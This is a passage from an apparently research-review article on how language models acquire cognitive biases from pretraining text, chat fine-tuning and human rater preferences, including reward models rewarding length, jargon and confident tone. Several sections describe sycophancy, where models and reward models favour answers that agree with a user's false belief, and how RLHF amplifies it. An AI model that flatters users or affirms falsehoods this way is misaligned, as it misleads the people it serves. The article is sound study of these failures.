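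The main experiment may also understate what fine-tuning can do. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Google's Flan-T5 had scored 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments and 0.86 for status quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are), while the LoRA copies averaged 0.10 and 0.19. The check on Llama2 and Mistral partly addresses this concern, because other people did most or all of that training and none of it used LoRA.

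"Pretraining" also covers more than the text. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in training text, and the experiment did not test which texts cause which bias. Grouping the models also cannot reveal a bias that they all share. If human writing had given OLMo and T5 exactly the same tendency to anchor, that tendency would not have helped to tell them apart. The experiment therefore explains the differences between models' biases better than it explains why models have biases at all.

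### Biases that chatbot training seems to add

Another study suggests that fine-tuning is a source of these errors. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people with four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. In the first of the study's four experiments, the models and 285 Americans faced 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

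The models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning that they favoured doing nothing even when acting would help more people. They also had a yes-no bias, a tendency to answer "no" however the question was worded. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model contradicts itself if it answers "no" both when asked whether you leave the meeting to help and when asked whether you stay in the meeting rather than help. The wording affected people's answers somewhat, but they had no such lean towards "no". Both biases appeared in the models again when the researchers reworded the dilemmas and when they used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum.

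The last experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version had both biases strongly. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Centaur's extra training data recorded what people chose, including in tasks where people are known to err, yet only training for chat produced these two biases.

Maier told Dolan that efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour had "induced the biases". The comparison supports attributing the biases to chat training as a whole, but it can't separate the effects of the example answers from those of the human ratings, and it covers only one family of models.

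Later work suggests that much of the yes-no bias has little to do with morality. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, separately varying the question, the order of the options and their labels. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 towards "no", of which 0.70 came from the word itself and 0.21 from its position among the options. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no bias towards either word, but it had a bias of 0.42 towards whichever answer endorsed the proposition, even when the options were labelled A and B.

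When the models stated their decisions in their own words, these problems mostly went away. Two other models that classified the decisions agreed 99.3% of the time, and the decisions were largely consistent with ratings the same models had given on numerical scales. The contradictions came largely from making the models answer in one word.

People answering surveys tend to agree with statements. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested somewhat older models for the same tendency and found that they instead leaned towards answering "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. This is a bias in the sense that it makes the models' choices inconsistent, but they can't have copied it from human survey answers.

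### How both results can hold

Cheung and colleagues (2025) compared one model before and after fine-tuning, while Itzhak and colleagues (2025) compared models that had all been fine-tuned to see which ones resembled each other.

Suppose pretraining leaves one model with an anchoring score of 0.05 and a certainty score of 0.20, and a second model with an anchoring score of 0.20 and a certainty score of 0.05. Suppose also that fine-tuning on any set of assistant conversations triples both scores. The first model then scores 0.15 for anchoring and 0.60 for certainty, and the second scores 0.60 and 0.15. A before-and-after comparison would correctly show that fine-tuning tripled both biases, and cross-tuning would correctly show that the pattern of biases came from pretraining.

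Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied models that abandon a correct answer in a multiple-choice test because the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B". In most models, four kinds of cue worked largely through the same few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Those heads already played this role in the pretrained models. Fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, was enough to activate them in chat format. The final stage of reinforcement learning then strengthened the effect of cues in almost every comparison.

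*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) also found a trace before fine-tuning, and reports that fine-tuning strengthened it three- to fivefold. But it found that pretrained models almost never act on cues, while Gupta and colleagues saw most of them do so in plain text. Prompt format might explain the disagreement.

A hint from a user differs from an anchor or a frame, so this mechanism may not apply to other biases. Fine-tuning could have produced the yes-no bias in particular. Cross-tuning can't rule that out, because it used two datasets of example answers and did not include RLHF. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) argues that models inherit cognitive biases from pretraining data and that RLHF amplifies them because the raters are biased too. Cross-tuning gives some support to the claim about pretraining,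 but the claim about RLHF needs evidence about the raters as well as a higher bias score after RLHF.

### Questions the model has seen before

Many of these tests are famous, and their answers are in textbooks. *Machine Psychology* (2023) warns that researchers who copy a question unchanged from a psychology study may only be measuring whether the model remembers it. A model that remembers the question might repeat the typical human mistake because articles about the experiment describe it, or give the correct answer because the same articles explain it.

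The most striking example is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. For instance, they might think a keen birdwatcher is more likely to be a truck driver in a birdwatching club than to be a truck driver. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on the original version of a well-known problem of this kind and on an edited version. Both versions offered a choice between an occupation and the same occupation plus membership of an activist group. Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times and the edited version incorrectly all 500 times. Because each set of 500 answers came from repeating one question, the results are weak evidence of how often the fallacy occurs in general, but a model that understood the underlying rule of probability would have applied it to both versions.

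*OptimismBench* (2026) found a similar gap between a famous rule and an obscure one. In English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke the conjunction rule. But they broke dose-response monotonicity in about 30% of cases. This rule roughly requires a probability to keep moving in one direction as a condition gets stronger. The gap may exist because few textbooks warn students about breaking this rule, though the rule may also be harder to follow.

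*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models could reproduce items from four widely used questionnaires and adjust their answers to reach a requested score. Those questionnaires measure traits such as personality, so the result only suggests that cognitive tests may be affected too. Malberg and colleagues' generated scenarios carry less of this risk than the disease problem or the wheel of fortune, though a model may still recognise an anchoring question.

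### How recent reasoning models score

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. If their biases resembled hasty human judgement, more thinking should reduce them. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested this on seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, using 30 of Malberg and colleagues' scenarios, five for each of six biases.

Only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.16 and a positive average in every model. Framing was reversed in all seven models and averaged −0.34. The availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, was absent. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, had the largest reversal at −0.59, but its five scenarios gave such different results that the average is unreliable. Kraishan points out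 that a model that correctly calculated expected values and chose the higher one would produce this reversal.

Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered directly. Biases did not reliably shrink as models thought longer, although the range of thinking lengths was limited. Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than about 620 tokens of thought, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 however much it was allowed. Asking a model to repeat every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, and this could still be chance with so few scenarios.

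Newer models do better on some of the classic errors. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash along with two older open models. One task used medical-style tests. If 1% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, a person who tests positive has only an 8.3% chance of having it. People often neglect the low starting rate and guess far too high, but the models made almost no errors on this task.

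For anchoring, Jhang asked factual questions after showing a number from a random generator that was either 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low. The index was the gap between the logarithms of the two estimates divided by the gap between the logarithms of the two anchors, so an index of 1 means that the estimate moves fully with the anchor. By the same formula, the people in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment score about 0.31. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 0.95 when it answered directly. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 scored close to zero. However, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini could already answer many of the questions correctly, which left less room for the anchor to affect their estimates.

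Because of hindsight bias, people who learn how something turned out usually overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. The three recent models instead gave an outcome a slightly lower probability when they were told it and asked to set it aside than when they didn't know it. Status quo labels had no reliable effect when the prompt stated that the labels were random. Jhang cites an experiment by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments broke the conjunction rule, compared with 58.5% of people's.

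These results show no single trend. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models and found answers consistent with a human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, with less bias in larger models. Kraishan's anchoring result came from questions about how much to allocate or expect, where there is no fact to recall. A model that makes no arithmetic errors can still let an irrelevant number influence a budget. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) discuss how to interpret low bias scores in a comment titled *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

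### Which patterns point to human text

Belief bias and anchoring are the strongest candidates for biases inherited from humans. Many models show both in the same direction as people do, including on questions that researchers generated for the tests. Earlier studies also found belief bias in models that had only been pretrained, before any rater could have rewarded it.

Even so, anchoring could plausibly arise without any human error in the training data. A number in ordinary text is usually relevant to the numbers that follow it. A model trained on the writing of perfectly rational people would learn to use such numbers, and might then use the 74% in the manager's question too. A model's resemblance to people is therefore weak evidence that it learned a bias from their errors, unless the details also match, such as which anchors work and which arguments mislead.

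A bias that is much stronger in models than in people, such as Qwen3-8B's anchoring or the omission bias in chatbots, could be an inherited tendency that training enlarged. It could equally have another cause and happen to be in the same direction as the human bias. The format of the answers or fine-tuning better explains the lean towards "no" and the tendency to choose the last option, since people don't share them in this form. Simple mistakes shouldn't count as inherited biases either. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes earlier work in which many of the models' wrong answers came from slips such as bad arithmetic, not from the error the question was designed to provoke.

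When a finished model lacks a human bias or shows the reverse, it isn't simply copying human judgement. Pretraining may still have given it the bias, which fine-tuning then removed or reversed. Kraishan suggests this as one explanation for the reversed framing effect, but did not test the pretrained versions.

Researchers could get more direct evidence by changing the training text, as Li and colleagues did with 4chan. For anchoring, this would mean pretraining otherwise identical models on corpora with different shares of anchored estimates, then checking whether anchoring rises with the share. None of the studies here did this, so the evidence that these biases come from human text still rests on comparisons between finished models.

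## What human raters reward besides quality

Raters' biases reach a reward model only if they affect which answers the raters choose. A rater usually has a minute or two to compare two answers, often on a subject they know little about. They can see that an answer is long, tidy or confident much more easily than they can find out whether it is right.

### The rating task

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) published their instructions to raters in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. Raters read a request, such as how to make sloe gin, and two answers from different models. They scored each answer from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) by whatever criteria seemed important to them, imagining they had sent the request and considering "how happy would you personally be to receive each of the responses?" They earned £0.30 per pair and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less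 than a minute and a half on each pair, and some requests contained a whole news article to summarise.

Other raters checked the same answers for ten kinds of error, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. In a comparison of the two sets of ratings, refusing a reasonable request was associated with a drop of 0.95 points in the overall score, a factual error with a drop of 0.35, and misrepresenting information from the request with a drop of 0.21. Raters may mind a refusal more than a false claim, but a refusal is also easier to notice.

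First impressions seem to affect the error checks too. To test whether raters were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to an unrelated request. Raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although they were told to judge the facts regardless of the request.

### Length, lists and jargon

In Hosking and colleagues' data, longer answers scored higher until they were long enough to become repetitive. Raters may be biased toward length, or they may be judging well, since longer answers often contain more content. To tell which, researchers have to vary the length while keeping the content the same.

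In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how five traits affect people's judgments of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add one trait. For jargon, it turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can accidentally change other things, such as a clumsy phrase, so the model then rewrote the new version to remove the trait. The two rewritten versions should therefore differ mainly in that trait. The researchers made 100 such pairs for each trait and asked three people to judge each pair.

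They then tested four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges. The models favoured the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. They also measured how often a model's choice differed from that of the human majority, which they call miscalibration. For the reward models, this averaged 39.4% over the five traits.

The 89.5% preference for lists is less serious than it looks, because people chose lists about as often, and reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, the models disagreed with people in more than 50% of pairs, so a coin toss would have matched people's choices better. The vagueness test used mostly scientific questions, where a broad answer that commits to nothing is clearly worse. Some of the disagreement must come from the people, since a majority vote of three people is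 a noisy standard.

To find out where the reward models' habits came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from their training data. When only one answer in a pair used a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Yet people liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs than that figure suggests, probably because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise. A reward model learns only from which answer won, so it can easily learn to reward the jargon itself. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not train a reward model on balanced data to see whether the habit disappeared.

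Reward models can also favour length when their training labels do not. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on real comparisons after randomly swapping the winner and loser in some of them. With half of the labels swapped, the data contained no information about the raters' preferences, but the models' scores still rose with length. The correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 after training on the original labels. A reward model's preference for long answers is therefore not proof that its raters preferred them.

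Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair their reward models with extra training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given trait, such as jargon, and asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, keeping the same winner. A reward model can learn from such pairs that the trait doesn't make up for a worse answer. They mixed these pairs with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, and trained the reward models further on the mixture.

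Training on the extra pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Average disagreement over all five traits fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not originally favoured either trait more than people did, and the extra pairs always count against the trait. Using this repair therefore requires knowing beforehand which traits people don't want.

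### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer some requests "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and others in a cautious, uncertain way. Raters saw the answers but not the instructions. Because a change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, the researchers checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

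| Tone of the answers | Raters found a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the most errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers checked at most about 60 answers of each kind, so the differences between their three figures could be partly chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be explained that way.

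Answers that sounded more assertive also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This is weaker evidence of bias, since raters may find an answer more assertive because it is good. The experiment used models from 2023. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes are presumably harder for a hurried rater to spot.

Training on human comparisons can reduce a model's reward for style. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared an open reward model before and after its developers trained it on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two answers. Before this training, eloquent text scored 1.40 points higher than other text when the remaining features were equal. Afterwards the advantage was 0.81 points, while harmless text had gained an advantage of 2.09 points over harmful text. The reward model had therefore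 learned most of its preference for eloquence before it was trained on these raters' choices.

### Agreement with the user

Agreement is harder to separate from quality, because users are often right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) is the standard early study. It used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when the others stayed the same.

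The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of an answer winning, but no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters would choose a falsehood over a correction. They collected 266 misconceptions and prepared two answers to a user who believed each one. The first explained why the user was wrong. The second was meant to agree as convincingly as possible, and a reward model had picked it as the best of 4,096 attempts. Five people compared each pair without access to the internet. They usually chose the correction, but less often for the harder misconceptions. The reward model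 used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

When the correction only stated briefly that the user was wrong, the same reward model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time. Part of the apparent reward for agreement may therefore be a reward for explaining at length. The human result is limited in a different way, because none of the raters was the user who held the belief. The experiment shows that a well-written falsehood can mislead a third party, but it doesn't measure how much people enjoy having their own views confirmed.

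In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, human raters chose the more sycophantic response about half the time, so flattery by itself did not sway them. General-purpose models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. The human raters were reading praise meant for someone else, so the finding may not apply to ordinary users who rate their own conversations.

A more recent analysis separates cases where the user is right from those where the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model score how agreeable each answer was, from a strong challenge to explicit approval, and judge whether the user's claim was valid. In two checks, the model's labels matched human labels about 92% of the time. For three datasets, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted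 the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues used, raters' preference for agreement was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. In Chatbot Arena, it was strongest when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries to study differences in values, shows almost no such preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions matter, because a visitor to Chatbot Arena may simply pick a favourite, while a Community Alignment rater may be thinking about values. The datasets also differ in their requests and in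 the models that answered them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

Raters can cause sycophancy even if they reward agreement only when the user is right. If most users in a dataset are right, most answers that agree with the user will be rated highly, and a reward model may learn to give high scores to agreement in general, even when the user is wrong.

### Familiar wording

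People tend to like what is familiar and easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters therefore favour typical text, and that this is one reason chatbots repeat themselves. For example, a model may tell the same joke each time someone asks for one about coffee.

They measure how typical an answer is by the probability that a pretrained model gives it. A rater's score for an answer is then

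score = true usefulness + α × log(probability of the answer) + noise

where α is zero if raters have no taste for the typical. To estimate it, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. From this the researchers formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, raters found the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did, both far too large to be chance.

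However, two equally correct answers can differ in quality. The more predictable one may also be clearer or better organised, and a helpfulness rating should credit that. The estimates may therefore include some good judgement as well as bias.

The same formula explains how a mild taste could lead to a large loss of variety. RLHF usually includes a penalty, β, for moving away from the model's original probabilities. With this penalty, the ideal result of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

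(original probability)^γ × exp(true usefulness / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two jokes are equally funny and the original model told the first twice as often as the second. The trained model tells the first joke four times as often as the second if γ is 2, and 32 times as often if γ is 5. The formula needs the probability of the whole answer, but the researchers estimated α from per-token averages, so their estimate of 0.57 can't be used in it directly.

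Other research partly supports this account. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in which a model's outputs stayed varied through fine-tuning on example answers but became less varied when training on preference data began. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuned models do not always lose variety and, depending on the model and the data, can be more varied than the text they should match.

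Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no training. The user asks for, say, five jokes and the probability of each, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this produced output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. Asking for probabilities may not be what helps, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once.

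### How steady the labels are

All of these measurements assume that raters would make the same choice if asked again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of scores from 1 to 100 for models' answers, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Most repeat ratings were steadier, but scores differed by 15 points or more in about 20% of the 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges.

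Wording also affected judgments of harm. In PluriHarms, a dataset of requests that people rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100, one rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged requests to be 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Random inconsistency would largely cancel out rather than produce such a gap. Removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

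That figure is hard to interpret because removing raters at random would also flip some close votes. The scale itself may also link consistency to severity, since someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model. A developer also couldn't easily screen for such raters in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained little or none of the inconsistency.

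Wu found that raters may not notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of answers, then explained their choices on a second page. In 200 cases, the second page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice, and they noticed only 9% of the time. One person had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, this person praised it as "specific and accurate".

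The experiment shows that a written justification is poor evidence of a firm preference, which is a problem for projects that ask raters to explain their choices as a quality check. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because the swap happened after people had chosen. Some people who didn't notice the swap still gave reasons that fitted their real choice.

Raters' working conditions might also affect their choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and approval. If strain affected 20% of the labels and made raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall rate of choosing it would rise by 3 points, and collecting more labels would not reduce that shift. The paper proposes a way to test this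 hypothesis, but it is so far untested. The evidence of strain comes mainly from workers who moderate violent or abusive content, with little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

Some labels are probably just mistakes. The reward model that Revel and colleagues studied disagreed with the human choice in 26% of HH-RLHF pairs, even after training on them. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed both before and after that training. The two models may make the same mistakes, but it is also plausible that many of these human choices were careless or were between responses of nearly equal quality.

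### When users want the trait

Users may want some of these traits. A list is easier to scan, a model should agree with a user who is right, and a confident tone can be useful if the confidence is justified. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for comparing chatbots, notes that the influence of style is hard to separate from genuine preference. The experiments above suggest several ways to separate them.

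Rewriting an answer to change one trait shows whether people like the trait itself or something that usually comes with it. By this test, people like lists themselves, at least for the short questions in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, but not jargon. Training a reward model to dislike lists would therefore override a real preference. For agreement, the useful comparison is between users who are right and users who are wrong, because a lean towards agreement that disappears when the user is wrong is not sycophancy.

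Another approach is to give raters the information they lacked and see whether they change their minds. Few people who chose a confident answer would stand by it after learning that its central claim was false. Hosking and colleagues came close to testing this when they also collected overall scores from raters who had just checked for errors. These raters' scores were more closely related to the errors than the scores of raters who had not checked. Raters therefore probably neglect some factual errors because they do not notice them, though being asked about errors may also make people give them more weight.

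Ghafouri and colleagues list further signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time and across equivalent wordings, fits the person's related attitudes, and predicts their behavior. A rater's preference for a soothing answer, for example, would be more convincing if they still had it a week later. Most preference datasets don't allow these checks, because raters rarely judge the same answer twice.

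A preference for familiar wording could pass every one of these tests and still produce a result nobody wants. A rater may sincerely prefer the well-known coffee joke to an odd one, and may choose it again next week. But raters compare two answers at a time, so nobody asks them whether they want to hear the same joke every time.

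## How training enlarges a bias in human judgements

A slight bias in human judgements can become a strong bias in a model trained on them. Glickman and Sharot (2024) demonstrated this with faces in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers had made each face by blending a sad and a happy expression of the same person, so they knew the correct answers. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time.

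Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, half of which were again more sad. The network answered "more sad" for 65.33% of them, a bias of 15 percentage points, compared with 3 in the human answers. When they trained the network on the correct answers instead, it got 96% of the new sets right and had a bias of only 1 point, so the network's design did not cause the larger bias.

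### Why noisy answers enlarge a lean

People got only 63% of the sets right. Glickman and Sharot tested whether this inconsistency caused the larger lean by training the network on two artificial datasets. The answers in both had the same 3-point lean, but they were almost entirely correct in one and random in the other.

| Answers used for training | Share "more sad" | Share correct | Network's share of "more sad" |
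|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with 3% switched | 53% | 97% | 53% |
| People's own answers | 53% | 63% | 65% |
| Random, with a slight lean | 53% | 50% | 100% |

If the answers are random, the faces don't help predict them. A network that answered "more sad" for a random 53% of the sets would match 50.2% of the training answers, while one that always answered "more sad" would match 53%. Training therefore favours always giving the more common answer.

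People's own answers fall between these extremes. When a set is clearly happy, most people presumably answer "more happy", and the network learns to do the same. But when a set is nearly balanced, slightly more people answer "more sad" than "more happy", and the network matches the most answers by always answering "more sad".

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) worked out a general version of this in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*. The most accurate classifier starts with a score that favours the more common label, then adds the evidence from each case. If 53% of the labels are "sad", the starting score is ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Strong evidence for the other label easily outweighs that, but when the evidence is weak, the classifier often still picks "sad".

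Suppose the evidence is a single measurement that follows a bell curve in each group. If the averages of the sad and happy groups are two standard deviations apart, Leino and colleagues' formula gives "sad" as the best answer in 53.5% of cases. This share rises to 60% when the averages are half a standard deviation apart, and to 89% when they are a tenth of a standard deviation apart. If the two labels are equally common, "sad" is the best answer in half of cases, however far apart the averages are.

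Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification unavoidable, because any correction makes the classifier match the labels less often. But the labels in the face experiment were people's answers, and some of those were wrong. Correcting the network's bias would make it worse at predicting people's answers, but it would probably judge the faces more accurately.

They also found an avoidable kind. With too little data, the usual training method gives too much weight to features that are only slightly informative. If most of those features point towards one label, the model predicts that label too often, even when both labels are equally common. Removing such features eliminated 95% of this bias in one network that labelled photos of celebrities as attractive or not. Glickman and Sharot had only 5,000 training examples, so this effect may also have contributed to their result.

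### How the network changed people's judgements

Fifty new participants first judged 150 sets of faces on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more sets, and for each one they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they changed their answer 32.72% of the time.

Participants' initial answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, also drifted. The share of "more sad" rose from 50.72% in the first of six blocks to 61.44% in the last. Glickman and Sharot describe this as a feedback loop that increases people's initial bias. But these participants had lost almost all of their slight early bias towards "more sad" with practice before they started working with the network, so they mostly picked up the network's bias.

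People did not have the same effect on each other. One group studied 100 answers from the original participants and then judged new sets. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, about as often as the people they had learned from. Another 50 people saw this group's answers instead of the network's, and how often they answered "more sad" barely changed (50.6% before, 51.45% during).

The researchers also misled some participants about whether the answers they saw came from a person or an AI. Participants reached 55.28% in the last block when they saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and 54.6% when they saw human answers but believed they came from an AI. Both the network's stronger bias and the belief that an AI was answering therefore seem to have influenced participants.

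An accurate system can improve people's judgement in the same way. In another experiment, 120 people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised people's average error in that direction from 0.62 to 2.66 points. An algorithm that was always right reduced the average size of their errors from 15.03 to 13.48 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but relative to where they started, the two effects were about equal.

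Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. Participants picked the white man out of six faces as the most likely financial manager 32.36% of the time before seeing these images and 38.20% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no reliable change. The study did not compare the images with the generator's training data, so this result is evidence that the images influenced people, not that training amplified a bias. The researchers also did not test how long any of these effects last.

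### Turning comparisons into scores

RLHF can also enlarge a bias in human judgements when the model is a chatbot, which writes answers instead of choosing between two labels. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In their simplest case, a user has expressed a false belief, and every possible answer either agrees with it or corrects it.

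Reward models commonly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a score r and that the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. The chance that the rater prefers the higher-scored response is 62% when the scores differ by 0.5, 73% when they differ by 1, and 95% when they differ by 3. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these predictions, because they depend only on the differences. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the raters' choices.

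The formula can also convert a preference rate into a difference in score. If raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 62% of the time, the difference is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. This is the reward gap for agreement, which is the average reward of answers that agree minus the average reward of answers that don't. The 62% figure is invented, and it is a larger effect than Sharma and colleagues found for any single trait.

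Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. If shared beliefs are an important cause, people who rate answers to their own questions should reward agreement more than independent raters do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

### From scores to behaviour

RLHF subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, which here means the model as it was before this stage. The quantity to maximise is

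average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base model

The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. β is the strength of the optimisation, so a larger β makes change cheaper. (Zhang and colleagues' formula for repeated jokes used β for the penalty itself, which is the inverse.) The best possible result is

new probability = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

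where Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the base model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. The quantity to maximise can be rewritten as a constant minus 1/β times the KL divergence from this new distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when it is zero and the model follows the new distribution exactly.

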